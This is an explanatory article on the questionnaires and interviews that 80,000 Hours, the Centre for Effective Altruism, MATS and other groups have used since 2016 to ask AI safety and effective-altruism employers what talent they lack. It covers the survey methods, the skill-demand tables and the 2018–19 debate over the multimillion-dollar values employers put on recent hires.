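# Surveys of AI Safety Employers on the Talent They Need

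## Who asks AI safety employers what they need, and how

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Since 2016, career advisers, conference organisers and training programs have repeatedly used questionnaires and interviews to ask the people who run AI safety organisations which people or skills they lack. These talent-needs surveys record employers' stated needs. Those may differ from the jobs employers advertise, which *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* counts, and from the people they end up hiring.

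Some AI safety employers are teams inside AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where they study the risks of models their colleagues build. Others are nonprofits and small firms doing technical research, often with fewer than thirty staff. University groups, policy think tanks and government institutes make up much of the rest. Funders are also employers, because they hire grantmakers to decide which projects to pay for. One funder, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in the field, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of the published evidence on hiring.

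### Why effective altruism came first

The first surveys came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many early members chose "earning to give", taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary.

By the mid-2010s, some effective altruist organisations were working on the dangers of AI. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours ran the first survey in August 2016 and heard from 16 organisations. Its *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) lists them, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and AI Impacts, as well as charity evaluators and fundraising groups. AI safety employers were therefore first surveyed as part of a broader sample, and this continued for some years.

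The survey grew out of *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), in which 80,000 Hours argued that the movement focused too much on causes short of money and too little on causes short of people. AI safety was one of its examples. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for safety research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, its estimate of what the remaining good proposals required. The article reported that other rich donors wanted to fund researchers but doubted that enough existed. 80,000 Hours suggested measuring a cause's shortage of people by asking its leaders how they would trade extra funding against potential hires.

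The same article defined a cause as talent-constrained, for a particular type of worker, if adding one paid worker of that type would create much more progress than adding money equal to the worker's salary. Suppose a research engineer's salary is $150,000 a year. If an engineer whose salary was already covered would help far more than a $150,000 gift, the employer evidently cannot hire engineers at that salary, and the cause is talent-constrained for engineers. If the two would help about equally, it is not, since the employer could take the money and hire one. For economists, 80,000 Hours also explained the idea using elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by one percent. In a talent-constrained cause, output responds much more to the scarce type of worker than to the funds that would pay for one.

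The surveys use these terms more loosely. Respondents call their organisation talent-constrained if a lack of suitable people holds it back, and funding-constrained if a lack of money does. A bottleneck is the resource whose increase would most help an organisation or field do more, and it need not be people or money. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* lists insights, political capital, coordination and management among the other possibilities. An employer can therefore be short of both people and money, or of neither. One with enough money and good applicants may still be unable to grow because nobody has time to supervise a newcomer.

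### The organisations behind the surveys

80,000 Hours wants to know which careers to recommend. Its advice on management and operations work, in *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, relies on two AI safety talent surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker. Knowing what employers want also helps its staff fill a job board and advise people one-to-one.

Several of the surveys went to people invited to an invitation-only meeting of senior figures, which the Centre for Effective Altruism has run for years, first as the Leaders Forum and later as the Meta Coordination Forum. In 2019 the organisers collected nearly all the answers before the event, and the results informed the discussions there. Hiring was only part of the questionnaire, which also covered how to divide money among causes and what the movement was getting wrong.

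Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that conducts surveys, produced the questionnaire for the 2024 forum with the Centre and 80,000 Hours. The stated hope was to show everyone else how the movement's decision makers think. A year earlier, three members of the Centre's staff, Justen, Base and Li, had separately written to AI safety experts to ask for advice on field-building, which is work that enlarges or improves a field, such as training, recruiting, convening and grantmaking.

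MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, has a more immediate stake because it must decide whom to admit to its fellowship, a selective, time-limited training placement in which each participant works with a mentor. In the program's 2024 report, yams (a forum pseudonym), Jones and colleagues explained that the field had grown too large for a few people at MATS to follow by intuition. They also set out to check the common claim that AI safety mainly lacks research leaders. MATS is not neutral on the subject, since its recruitment notice *Senior Research Manager* calls reducing the risks of AI the world's "most urgent and talent-constrained problem".

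Other training bodies have made smaller efforts. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, spoke to hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two field-building groups, published an argument about the staff the field lacks, based on conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They used the same post to invite applications to a residency they had designed as a first step towards supplying those staff.

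### Four ways of asking

The simplest method is to give employers a list and count what they pick. In 2016, employers saw six roles and marked those they were looking to fill. The survey behind 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) offered 23 options, from operations to philosophy, and let each respondent pick up to six. The count shows how many employers want something but not how much any of them wants it. It also depends on what the list's writer chose to include. Economists, biologists and policy experts were not on the 2016 list and appeared in the results only because some employers wrote them in.

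Rating scales measure how strongly employers feel a need. 80,000 Hours began with a single scale from 1, predominantly talent-constrained, to 5, funding-constrained. An employer in urgent need of both people and money would have chosen 3, and so would one that lacked neither. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) removed that problem by giving respondents two separate scales, each from 0 to 4. But two directors can still give different scores to the same level of need. In 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism tried to make the numbers clearer by describing the ends of its scales. A 5 on funding meant that the organisation was considering shrinking to avoid running out of money. Surveys have also used scales to rate skills. Rethink Priorities asked respondents to score each skill from 1 to 7 for how valuable it would be to recruit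 over the next five years.

In a third approach, surveyors ask employers what sum of money they would value as much as a hire. The answers depend heavily on the wording. 80,000 Hours asked in 2018 what compensation an employer would need if a typical recent hire had to stop working, for that employer or anyone else, for three years. This measures the value of a past hire, whom the organisation has already found, trained and come to trust. The expected value of starting a search for a new hire ought to be lower, since the search takes time and may fail. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked respondents for three separate values: the value of hiring their first-choice applicant rather than their second choice, the value of filling a post rather than leaving it empty, and the value to the whole movement of a person of similar potential joining it. In a related question from 2017, 80,000 Hours asked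 leaders to estimate how much more good they would do with twice the funding, and how much more with twice the pool of applicants, adjusted for quality.

The last method is the interview. For the 2024 MATS report, yams and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews of between 30 minutes and two hours, while people at that year's Meta Coordination Forum had half an hour for a whole questionnaire, most of it about other topics. An interviewer can ask what a respondent means by "senior" or "good judgement" and can follow up an answer that makes no sense. At the end of its 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours suggested questioning fewer people at length until their views settled. However, readers get someone's synthesis of the answers instead of a tally. MATS described its second round, in late 2025, as a summary of impressions and not a quantitative study.

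The four kinds of survey can get very different answers from the same employer. In an invented example, a nonprofit with twelve staff and money in the bank tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It has one vacancy, for a research manager to plan projects and supervise the researchers. Its director answers all four kinds of survey in a single week.

The list has no entry for research managers, so she ticks "management". She also ticks machine learning, operations and policy, because she can think of uses for all of them. The post she most worries about filling now counts for as much as a policy expert she has no plans to hire. On a scale where 5 means that she can't get any of the people she needs, she gives herself a 3, remembering the 200 applications for her last junior opening. Asked next about money, she says she would want $60,000 to accept her second-choice manager instead of her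 first, and $400,000 to leave the post empty. She would want $1 million to go three years without the senior researcher she hired last year, whom she has trained and now relies on.

In the interview, she says that two of the applicants could probably do the job. She has hired neither, because nobody she trusts has worked with them and a proper trial would take six weeks of her own time. All her survey answers were honest, but a reader who saw only the tick, only the 3 or only the $400,000 would not have guessed that she is short of time.

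### What "need" can mean

Better wording would not clear up all the confusion, because employers use "need" to mean at least four things. One is headcount, the number of people of a given kind an employer would hire if they were available now. Another is the difference one more such person would make.

An employer can want far more researchers than managers and still gain most from hiring one more manager. This distinction came up in the discussion under the 2024 MATS report, which listed researchers who run experiments as the hires AI companies most wanted. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that the team's most important opening was for managers. MATS replied that the two claims were compatible. Its interviewees had said things like "50 more" experimenters, ten people to manage them and one or two to set new directions.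 But each additional manager makes room for five to ten more researchers.

How hard a role is to fill is separate from how many people an employer needs for it. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) lists the profiles that AI safety employers struggle to find. The list includes Mandarin speakers, though each employer presumably needs only a few. Conversely, an organisation may have work for a dozen capable juniors and find them easily.

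In the questionnaires from 2017 to 2019, respondents picked the skills needed by their own organisation and then those needed by effective altruism as a whole. The answers differed most visibly on policy experts, whom leaders wanted for the movement much more than for their own organisations. Leaders know their own vacancies but are guessing about everyone else's, though they are better informed than most. Organisations that don't yet exist also can't fill in a questionnaire. One reader of the 2024 MATS report thought that asking existing employers how many originators of new research agendas they need was a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

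### The main surveys

Until 2019, the surveys drew their respondents from effective-altruism organisations and their associates; most later efforts went to AI safety people directly. The 2016 survey counted organisations, while the next three counted individuals, sometimes five or six from the same employer. The number in the 2025 entry for 80,000 Hours comes from the title of another version of the results, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*.

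| Year | Who ran it | Whom they asked | How many answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 80,000 Hours | Effective-altruism organisations | 16 organisations |
| 2017 | 80,000 Hours | Leaders and staff of such organisations, mostly at the Leaders Forum | 38 of 44 people |
| 2018 | 80,000 Hours | Much the same group | 37 of 55 people |
| 2019 | Centre for Effective Altruism, with 80,000 Hours | Leaders Forum invitees | 33 of 56 people |
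| 2023 | Justen and colleagues | AI safety experts | 19 of 54 people |
| 2024 | yams and colleagues, for MATS | Senior researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts in AI safety | 31 interviews |
| 2024 | Rethink Priorities, with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours | Meta Coordination Forum attendees; other effective-altruism organisations | 25 people; 7 more in a shorter version |
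| 2025 | 80,000 Hours | AI safety hiring managers | 38 people |
| 2025 | MATS | Hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety | 23 interviews |
| 2026 or earlier | BlueDot | Hiring managers in AI safety research, policy and communications | More than 10 people |
| 2025–26 | Kairos and Constellation | Senior leaders of AI safety organisations | About 30 conversations |

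## 2016 to 2018: the first surveys of effective-altruism leaders

Effective altruists had a rough idea of whom their organisations wanted before 80,000 Hours ran its first survey. In 2015 Tyler Alterman and Roxanne Heston asked 15 leaders about their most pressing needs, while Sören Mindermann interviewed a few organisations in more depth. 80,000 Hours listed the needs that came up more than once, including people who knew the policy world, AI safety researchers, managers who "generally get stuff done", operations staff to handle finance and administration, and researchers who could compare causes. Most of these needs came up again in surveys over the next three years.

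### August 2016: sixteen organisations

Of the 16 organisations that answered 80,000 Hours' survey in 2016, ten were looking for generalist researchers, which in these early surveys means people who can investigate almost any question about how to do good. Later AI safety surveys use "generalists" for a different group, people who work in operations and management. Seven organisations wanted managers, seven wanted web developers, six wanted operations staff, five wanted marketing staff and five wanted administrative staff.

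The six options did not include machine-learning or AI safety researchers, so an institute short of them could say so only in the comments. Two respondents mentioned mathematics or AI researchers there. Several wrote that the movement as a whole needed specialist researchers more than generalists, although the count, which covered employers' own vacancies, seems to show the opposite. Others wanted experienced people, including one who asked for seasoned generalists "as opposed to competent, young up-and-comers".

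On a scale from 1 (predominantly talent-constrained) to 5 (funding-constrained), the average answer was 2.1. When 80,000 Hours gave larger organisations more weight, the average fell to 1.6, so larger organisations reported being more talent-constrained than smaller ones.

The way managers spent their time did not fit very well with the idea that people were much scarcer than money. On average, management teams spent 12% of their time on fundraising and only 9% on hiring, and the median was 10% for both. 80,000 Hours thought employers might believe that the right candidates did not exist, or might be neglecting recruitment. Employers might also have been working hard to keep the staff they had, which eases a shortage without counting as hiring. Money may also have been plentiful partly because managers spent so much time raising it.

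### August 2017: 38 leaders and staff

A year later 80,000 Hours approached 44 people, mostly at the Leaders Forum in Oakland, California, and 38 (86%) responded. Five were from Open Philanthropy, more than from any other organisation. Only four worked for employers devoted to AI: two at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one at AI Impacts and one at DeepMind. The DeepMind respondent was included mainly because they had recently left another organisation in the sample. Three more respondents came from the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied AI among other subjects.

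One respondent complained about the mix of respondents in the comments on the forum post where 80,000 Hours (2017) announced the results. By this person's count, 14 respondents worked for organisations that support or study the movement itself and 12.5 for organisations concerned with the far future, compared with 3 for poverty and 1.5 for animal welfare. (The halves are for an organisation that worked on two causes.) 80,000 Hours replied that it had looked for every organisation that had full-time staff and was either a founding part of the movement or founded or now led by committed effective altruists. These criteria excluded large charities the movement funds, such as the Against Malaria Foundation. The imbalance has little effect on what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reported about its own hiring, but it matters more for any claim about what the whole movement lacked.

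Respondents now rated themselves on two scales from 0 to 4, averaging 2.5 for talent constraint and 1.2 for funding constraint. Eighteen of them also answered the question from 80,000 Hours about how much more good their organisation could do with doubled resources. The headline averages were 28% more with twice the funding over the next three years and 49% more with twice the "quality-adjusted pool of applicants".

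Those averages weight organisations by budget, so an organisation with a fifth of the sample's combined budget got a fifth of the weight, split among its respondents. When every respondent counts equally, the estimates are 36% for doubled funding and 48% for doubled applicants. The estimate for applicants is still higher, but the gap is less than two-thirds as wide as in the weighted averages, because smaller organisations had more use for money.

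A bigger problem is that the question compares two doublings without giving the cost of either. Doubling a charity's budget might cost $1 million or $20 million, and nobody knows what it would cost to double the number of good applicants. A donor therefore could not tell from the 28% and 49% figures which to fund. 80,000 Hours also conceded that people might have understood a doubled pool in quite different ways.

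Employers with money but too few people could presumably have offered higher salaries, so 80,000 Hours asked the organisations that felt most short of talent about this. One respondent guessed that a 50% raise would increase hiring by about 10% but total costs by about 30%, since existing staff would expect the same raise. Some worried about resentment among existing staff, and one about looking worse to donors. Another faced institutional limits on pay. One doubted that money would help, because qualified people "just don't really exist". Another thought that enough people could eventually do the work, and that the hard part was training them and coming to trust them. A few, however, thought that higher pay or better recruiting would help.

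The skill employers mentioned most in 2017 was "good calibration, wide knowledge and ability to work out what's important", with 41 mentions. 80,000 Hours admitted that this was frustratingly vague, similar to asking for really smart people. It thought employers meant someone who could combine many kinds of information on a messy question and reach a practical recommendation, with the right degree of confidence and reasoning that others could check.

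### June 2018: the survey repeated

For the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours received responses from 37 of the 55 people it asked. Most answered in June, again around the time of the Leaders Forum in Oakland. The sample included OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, for the first time. Each had one respondent, bringing the number of respondents from organisations devoted to AI to five.

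The average ratings were 2.8 out of 4 for talent constraint and 1.5 for funding constraint. The 2017 averages were originally given as 2.5 and 1.2, which would mean that both constraints grew by 0.3. The 2018 report from 80,000 Hours gives the 2017 averages as 2.6 and 1.1, which would mean that talent constraint grew by 0.2 and funding constraint by 0.4. 80,000 Hours did not explain why the figures differ. One possible reason is that the earlier figures gave larger organisations more weight. 80,000 Hours dropped this weighting in 2018 because it took a lot of time and had made little difference. The sample is so small that changes of a few tenths mean very little.

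Many organisations reported that neither shortage was severe. 80,000 Hours guessed that these organisations were already the size they wanted to be, or lacked something else, such as insights or the capacity to manage more staff. Some may not have been trying very hard to hire. When asked how 80,000 Hours could help with hiring, one respondent said they had forgotten about its job board.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked respondents which types of talent their organisation, and then the whole movement, would "need more of over the next 5 years". The table shows the main results for both years. A dash means 80,000 Hours did not offer the option that year.

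| Skill | Own organisation, 2017 | Whole movement, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Whole movement, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, wide knowledge, working out what's important | 20 | 21 | – | – |
| Operations | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Management | 15 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| Generalist research | 20 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| Government and policy expertise | 6 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| Machine learning and AI expertise | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
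| The "hustle" to find out what matters most and set priorities | – | – | 10 | 15 |
| Founding and entrepreneurship | – | – | 9 | 14 |
| Movement building and public speaking | 8 | 14 | 5 | 8 |
| Administration and office management | 10 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Economics | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Forecasting | – | – | 6 | 6 |
| Other mathematics and statistics | 10 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Marketing and outreach | 8 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
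| Biology and life sciences | 2 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Web development | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Software development | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Philosophy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

### What changed and what stayed the same

Operations, the work of keeping an organisation running, rose the most. Its total across the two columns went from 23 mentions in 2017 to 41 in 2018, and it moved from a tie for fifth place to first. Part of the rise in rank came from a change in the options. The 2018 list replaced the top choice of 2017, good calibration and wide knowledge, with several narrower options. People who would have chosen that option could now choose the hustle to set priorities (25 mentions), forecasting (12) or broad general knowledge (9).

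That does not explain why twice as many people wanted operations staff for their own organisation. The need was not new, as one respondent in 2017 had written of desperately needing "top-notch operations people". But 80,000 Hours had also been drawing attention to it. It had published an article calling operations management one of the movement's biggest bottlenecks, and the archive for its *Operations at high impact organisations* includes podcast interviews from 22 June and 11 July 2018, around the time of the survey. Leaders who followed its work may have become more likely to select operations. In the comments under 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018), a reader named Colin Bested pointed out that "operations" covers everything from financial systems to events and hiring. Two employers who both asked for operations staff could therefore have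 been looking for very different people.

Mentions of machine-learning and AI expertise rose from 23 to 30. Most of the increase was in what respondents thought the movement needed. For their own organisations, mentions rose from 9 to 11, and the arrival of OpenAI and the Berkeley center alone could explain that.

Demand for web developers, by contrast, appeared to fall. They had tied for second place in 2016, but 80,000 Hours put them among the less-mentioned skills in 2017, noting that there had been significant demand "just last year". It suggested that some organisations had since made the hires they needed, and warned that demand could return just as fast. In 2016, there were 16 respondents choosing from six roles, and seven organisations wanted web developers. In 2017, eight of 38 respondents wanted them for their own organisation, choosing from 19 skills. Demand probably did fall,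 but the surveys can't show by how much because the question, the list and the unit of counting all changed.

The steadier results are more convincing. Generalist research had 33 mentions in both 2017 and 2018, while management rose from 33 to 37 and policy expertise from 29 to 30. All three had also come up in the 2015 interviews. 80,000 Hours took this stability as a reason for more confidence in the 2017 results. It is some evidence that leaders weren't answering at random, but many of the respondents and their organisations were the same in both years, so the consistent answers could also reflect a shared mistake.

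### What leaders wanted for the movement

In 2018, 23 respondents thought the effective altruism movement needed more policy experts, the highest number for any skill, but only seven wanted one for their own organisation. In 2017, the figures were 23 and six. A reader who saw only the combined totals would have wrongly thought that most effective altruist organisations were trying to hire policy experts.

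80,000 Hours could not tell whether leaders wanted these experts to join governments, work on policy at organisations outside the movement, or start new organisations. Julia Wise, commenting on the post, thought that existing organisations would not want to hire them but would very much like to see people with an effective altruist approach working in government. If she was right, a young person who studied public policy because of the survey could find that hardly any of the surveyed employers would hire them.

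In other rows the gap was reversed. Eight respondents in 2017 wanted web developers for themselves, but none thought the movement was short of them. The same was true of people "extremely enthusiastic" about reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Leaders may have assumed that such people were already common in the movement but hard to recruit to their own staff.

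Leaders' opinions about the whole movement also depended on which causes they favoured. In 2018, 18 respondents thought the best of four places to donate was a fund for improving the long-term future, a category in which effective altruists usually include AI risk. Only one chose global development. Such a group would naturally want more AI researchers. When 80,000 Hours asked 13 staff of animal-welfare and anti-poverty organisations the same question, opinion was much more divided.

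The leaders did agree about where the movement was losing potential. In 2017, 22 people at the forum picked which of five stages of involvement, from first hearing of effective altruism to working on it with full dedication, most held the movement back. They thought the main difficulty was turning moderately involved people into full-time workers on the most important problems, followed by helping those workers achieve more. Few picked the early stages. The answers in 2018 were almost identical, and 80,000 Hours moved its material towards the later stages.

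### One hire now or two later

Surveyors also measured how urgent the shortages were, using a discount rate, the percentage by which something is worth less for each year it is delayed. In 2017 the median rate for donations was 14%, meaning that $100 today was as good as $114 next year. Individual answers ranged from 3% to 44%, and the highest came from young projects that could run out of money. 80,000 Hours reported an average of 12%, weighted by organisation size. In 2018 it gave the 2017 average as 15%, which is the unweighted average of the 17 published answers.

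In the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours asked leaders what donation in three years' time would be as valuable as $100,000 now. The median annual discount rate was 16%, which corresponds to an answer of about $156,000. The average was 28%, because six people gave rates above 50%.

Respondents then answered the same kind of question about people. They had to think of their last good hire and say how many years later two people of the same ability would have to appear for that to be as good as the one person appearing when they did. The median answer was two years.

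To turn that into a yearly rate, call the rate *r*. A hire who arrives in two years is worth 1/(1 + *r*)² as much as the same hire today, and two of them are worth 2/(1 + *r*)². The respondent considers this equal to one hire today, so:

2/(1 + *r*)² = 1

(1 + *r*)² = 2

*r* = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41

The rate is therefore 41% a year, so one hire today is as good as 1.41 hires next year, or two the year after. At the 16% rate for donations, two hires in two years would be worth about one and a half today, and any employer should wait for them. Three respondents would have waited only six months for the second person, a rate of 300%, since value must double twice in a year. One respondent in ten would have waited six years or more, a rate of 12% or less.

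80,000 Hours called the rates astonishingly high and did not trust them. People, unlike dollars, aren't interchangeable, and some respondents said they placed little value on the second hire because their organisation had no use for two people with the same skills. Anyone who reasoned this way was comparing a person now with the same person later, and would see little reason to accept even a short wait. 80,000 Hours had meant respondents to assume that the second person could do good elsewhere. It also doubted that they had thought the question through in the time they had.

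Still, some of the impatience may have been real. A project can fail for lack of one person. Someone who joins now can later recruit and manage others, so the benefits compound. An employer who thinks its problem is extremely urgent will also see any delay as harmful. Readers couldn't tell from the survey how much of the impatience came from these reasons and how much from confusion, and 80,000 Hours strongly advised them against changing their careers over the results.

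### Putting a price on people

The most quoted answers were in dollars. In 2016, 80,000 Hours asked employers how large a donation would make up for not having hired their most recent recruit. Twelve answered, with an average of $505,000 and a median of $307,000. The organization later noticed that the question did not specify whether the donation was one-off or annual. A one-off donation would have to cover the recruit's whole time in the job, so in March 2017 it divided the figures by four, the number of years someone in their late twenties typically stays in a job. This gave a range of $126,000 to $505,000 a year for the average and $77,000 to $307,000 a year for the median.

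In 2017 and 2018, respondents estimated the value of a past hire over a fixed three-year period, and the amounts were much larger. The middle column of the table shows the 2017 answers as 80,000 Hours restated them a year later.

| Value of a past hire | 2017, first report | 2017, as restated in 2018 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, average | $7.6 million | $8.2 million | $7.4 million |
| Senior, median | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
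| Junior, average | $1.2 million | $1.3 million | $1.05 million |
| Junior, median | $250,000 | $250,000 | $450,000 |

80,000 Hours did not explain why the 2017 averages changed. Two extra answers of zero in the first calculation would account for both gaps, but that is a guess. The averages are sensitive to individual answers, and removing one outlier lowers the 2017 figure for senior hires from $7.6 million to $3.6 million. 80,000 Hours described the 2018 answers as very similar to those of the year before, which is reasonable for the averages, but the median for a senior hire had tripled.

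Estimates varied widely. In 2018, a tenth of respondents valued a senior hire at $380,000 or less, and another tenth at $20 million or more. Senior hires were typically chief executives or directors of research or operations, while junior hires were typically research assistants, events organisers or web developers.

80,000 Hours also asked leaders about people they would not necessarily employ themselves, starting with how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical AI safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median answer was $2.5 million and the average was $3.29 million. For someone able to join an AI strategy team, which studies how institutions should handle the technology, the median was $1.43 million and the average was $3.95 million. The median was higher for technical researchers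 but the average was higher for strategy researchers, so these figures don't show which group leaders valued more.

Only 18 people answered, and the whole sample included five respondents from AI organisations, so most of these prices probably came from people who worked elsewhere. The prices also depended on guesses about how Open Philanthropy would otherwise spend the money. Someone who expected it to go to another AI project that year should have named a lower price than someone who thought of it as the funder's last grant, perhaps for global health thirty years later.

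Six staff members of animal-welfare and anti-poverty organisations answered the question about past hires. Their median figures were $275,000 for a senior colleague and $37,500 for a junior one, roughly a tenth of what the main group had given. Yet staff from these organisations also felt shorter of people than of money, rating their talent constraint at 3.6 and their funding constraint at 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their figures were probably lower because an extra dollar meant more to them. An employer that can easily raise another million will ask for a lot of money before giving up a colleague, even one no better than those elsewhere. In October 2018 people debated whether the multimillion-dollar figures could be accurate and what they meant, and 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* set out the possible explanations in May 2019.

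## 2018 to 2019: the dispute over what a talent gap meant

When 80,000 Hours published its 2018 survey in October, readers saw a contradiction. Leaders valued a recent junior hire at a median of $450,000 and a senior one at $3 million, and nine of the 27 who answered would have given up $10 million or more to keep a senior hire for three years. Yet the surveyed organisations had hired only about 30 to 50 people over the previous year, and they sometimes turned away applicants who looked qualified.

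Peter Hurford of Rethink Priorities, himself an employer, was one of the first to object. He commented under 80,000 Hours' announcement that he had no trouble finding junior staff and was turning down strong senior applicants. His organisations were held back by money, management capacity and the fear of growing too quickly. Hurford wondered whether he was less picky than other employers, or whether a looser focus on the long-term future brought him better applicants. That December Jon Behar reported much the same from The Life You Can Save, an anti-poverty charity. Neither ran an AI safety organisation, so their experience is weak evidence about hiring in that field, but it does bear on the survey's headline, which was about effective-altruism organisations in general.

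### Why employers with valuable staff hired slowly

80,000 Hours replied within three days in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018), where "EA" stands for effective altruism. It mainly argued that leaders had estimated the value of a past hire, not of searching for a new one.

Recruiting and training take senior staff away from work such as making grants or meeting officials. Most of the surveyed groups had fewer than 30 people, and a group that small can absorb only a few newcomers a year without confusion. If it has two places to fill, it will care a great deal about who gets them and still reject the third-best applicant, however good. One bad hire can demoralise a team and undo the work of several good ones. Many managers also won't trust a newcomer with high-stakes work without a long period of supervision.

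Some of the high figures may also have come from organisations with little use for more money. Respondents could have imagined passing the money on to a needier group, but 80,000 Hours suspected that they often did not.

The two values can be far apart. In an invented example, a charity employs a researcher whose next three years of work, after subtracting salary and supervision, will do as much good as a $600,000 gift to a group short of money. The charity has plenty of money, so an extra dollar does only half as much good there. Its director doesn't think of giving the money away, and so answers the survey question with $1.2 million.

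The director then considers looking for a second researcher who is just as able. These are the assumptions, with all amounts in dollars given to the group short of money:

| Part of the search | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Senior staff time spent searching | $150,000 |
| Chance that the search ends in a hire | 60% |
| Senior staff time spent training the hire | $100,000 |
| Chance that the hire works out | 50% |
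| Value of a hire who works out, with six months lost to learning the job | $500,000 |
| Damage done by a hire who does not work out | $100,000 |

In thousands of dollars, the expected value of the search is:

−150 + 0.6 × (−100 + 0.5 × 500 − 0.5 × 100) = −150 + 0.6 × 100 = −90

The director would want $1.2 million to make up for losing the current researcher, but expects to lose $90,000 by advertising for another. Nearly half of that gap arises because the charity has little use for extra money, which doubles the director's answer from $600,000 to $1.2 million. About a quarter comes from the risk that the search won't produce someone who works out. Without that risk, the search would be worth $250,000, even after subtracting the value of the senior staff time it takes.

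Real searches may have cost less than this. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, replying to critics under the October post, guessed that hiring someone took about a month of senior time, and that a senior month was worth five junior ones. Over three years, that would reduce the value of a junior hire by 5/36, or 14%, and lower the median only to about $390,000. Todd did not think the cost of hiring was the main reason for the high figures. But his estimate leaves out the chance of failure, which could be considerable. In 2018 Open Philanthropy put candidates for research posts through long tests and then a paid trial. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote about the process, said it usually took about two months of working with candidates in person to judge their fit. 80,000 Hours quoted this in May 2019, in its fuller explanation of the figures.

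### Were the figures simply wrong?

The May 2019 explanation also discussed whether some hires might really be worth millions. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to the charities it recommended. A researcher who made those recommendations 1% more effective would add the equivalent of $1 million a year.

Small differences in what applicants produce can also become large differences in their value to an employer, once the employer subtracts the cost of managing them. 80,000 Hours gives the example of three possible hires who each take up $100,000 of a manager's time a year and produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000. The first adds $50,000, the second $10,000 and the third nothing. The first produces only 36% more than the second but is worth five times as much to the employer. This would explain how an organisation could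 receive many respectable applications and still feel short of people.

80,000 Hours still thought it likely that mistakes had pushed the figures up. Most respondents had apparently thought about the question for only a couple of minutes, and losing a colleague is much easier to picture than how the team would adapt or what it might do with the money. Respondents may also have forgotten that a departure frees the manager's time, and some may have wanted their organisation's work to look important. Other errors may have pushed the figures down. For example, a leader could easily overlook that a junior hire might become a manager who could take on more staff later. 80,000 Hours could not say how much each explanation contributed, so nobody could correct the figures for these errors.

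### The critics: too little capacity to use people

Hurford welcomed the October explanation and agreed with most of it. He still thought that publishing large figures alongside talk of talent gaps would mislead people into training for these jobs. He wrote that asking employers what they would pay for a future hire would be more informative.

Another commenter under the 80,000 Hours post blamed the vocabulary more than the dollar figures. The commenter argued that organisations were calling themselves talent-constrained while unable to use the talent available, which was as confusing as calling themselves funding-constrained with no use for more funding. The similar terms led readers to treat people and money alike, as if a shortage of either meant that more should be sent. The commenter preferred "hiring bottleneck" or "organizational capacity bottleneck".

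A third critic, who posted as AGB and had recruited for an employer outside the movement, argued that if hiring took so many resources, that was a reason to earn money and donate it, because a donor does not need to be interviewed, trained or supervised. AGB also argued that even someone with a job offer should not use the survey's figures, because at that stage the employer had only evaluated them. The employer still had to train them and come to trust them, which AGB thought took far more resources.

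80,000 Hours answered that about half the cost of hiring had been incurred by the time of an offer, depending on whether there had been a trial. It added that expensive hiring also reduces the value of a donation meant to pay for new staff, so the two effects should cancel out. AGB disagreed, arguing that organisations already growing as fast as they were willing to would not spend an extra donation on hiring. They might raise salaries, advertise or give the money to someone else. AGB was right that a person choosing between a job and a donation needed a lower figure than the survey gave. How much lower depended on the employer, and if the employer had no good use for money either, the donor would do better to give elsewhere.

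Critics also disagreed with 80,000 Hours about what happens to the applicant who comes second. AGB gave an example under 80,000 Hours' announcement. Suppose candidate A would produce $500,000 of value a year in a job and candidate B would produce $400,000. If B does nothing useful after losing to A, A's application adds only $100,000 a year. If B finds something nearly as valuable to do, it adds close to $500,000. AGB thought people in the movement usually assumed the second outcome, and had once found it plausible too. But AGB now thought it more likely than not that B would be unemployed for a long time, or would keep an ordinary job and donate modest sums. In that case, another good applicant for junior jobs would add little.

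An employer can truthfully report that it gains a lot from its best applicant, even if one more applicant would add almost nothing to the world. Which of these a career adviser should focus on depends on how many good people are already applying, which the survey did not measure.

### Senior roles and junior roles

A commenter called Greg made the most practical proposal in the debate. He thought that "talent-constrained" covered two kinds of job, and that it described the first kind fairly well. These were roughly senior roles, such as running a research group or an organisation's operations. Employers would take everyone who met the very high standard for these roles, and people who met it needed little supervision and often supervised others.

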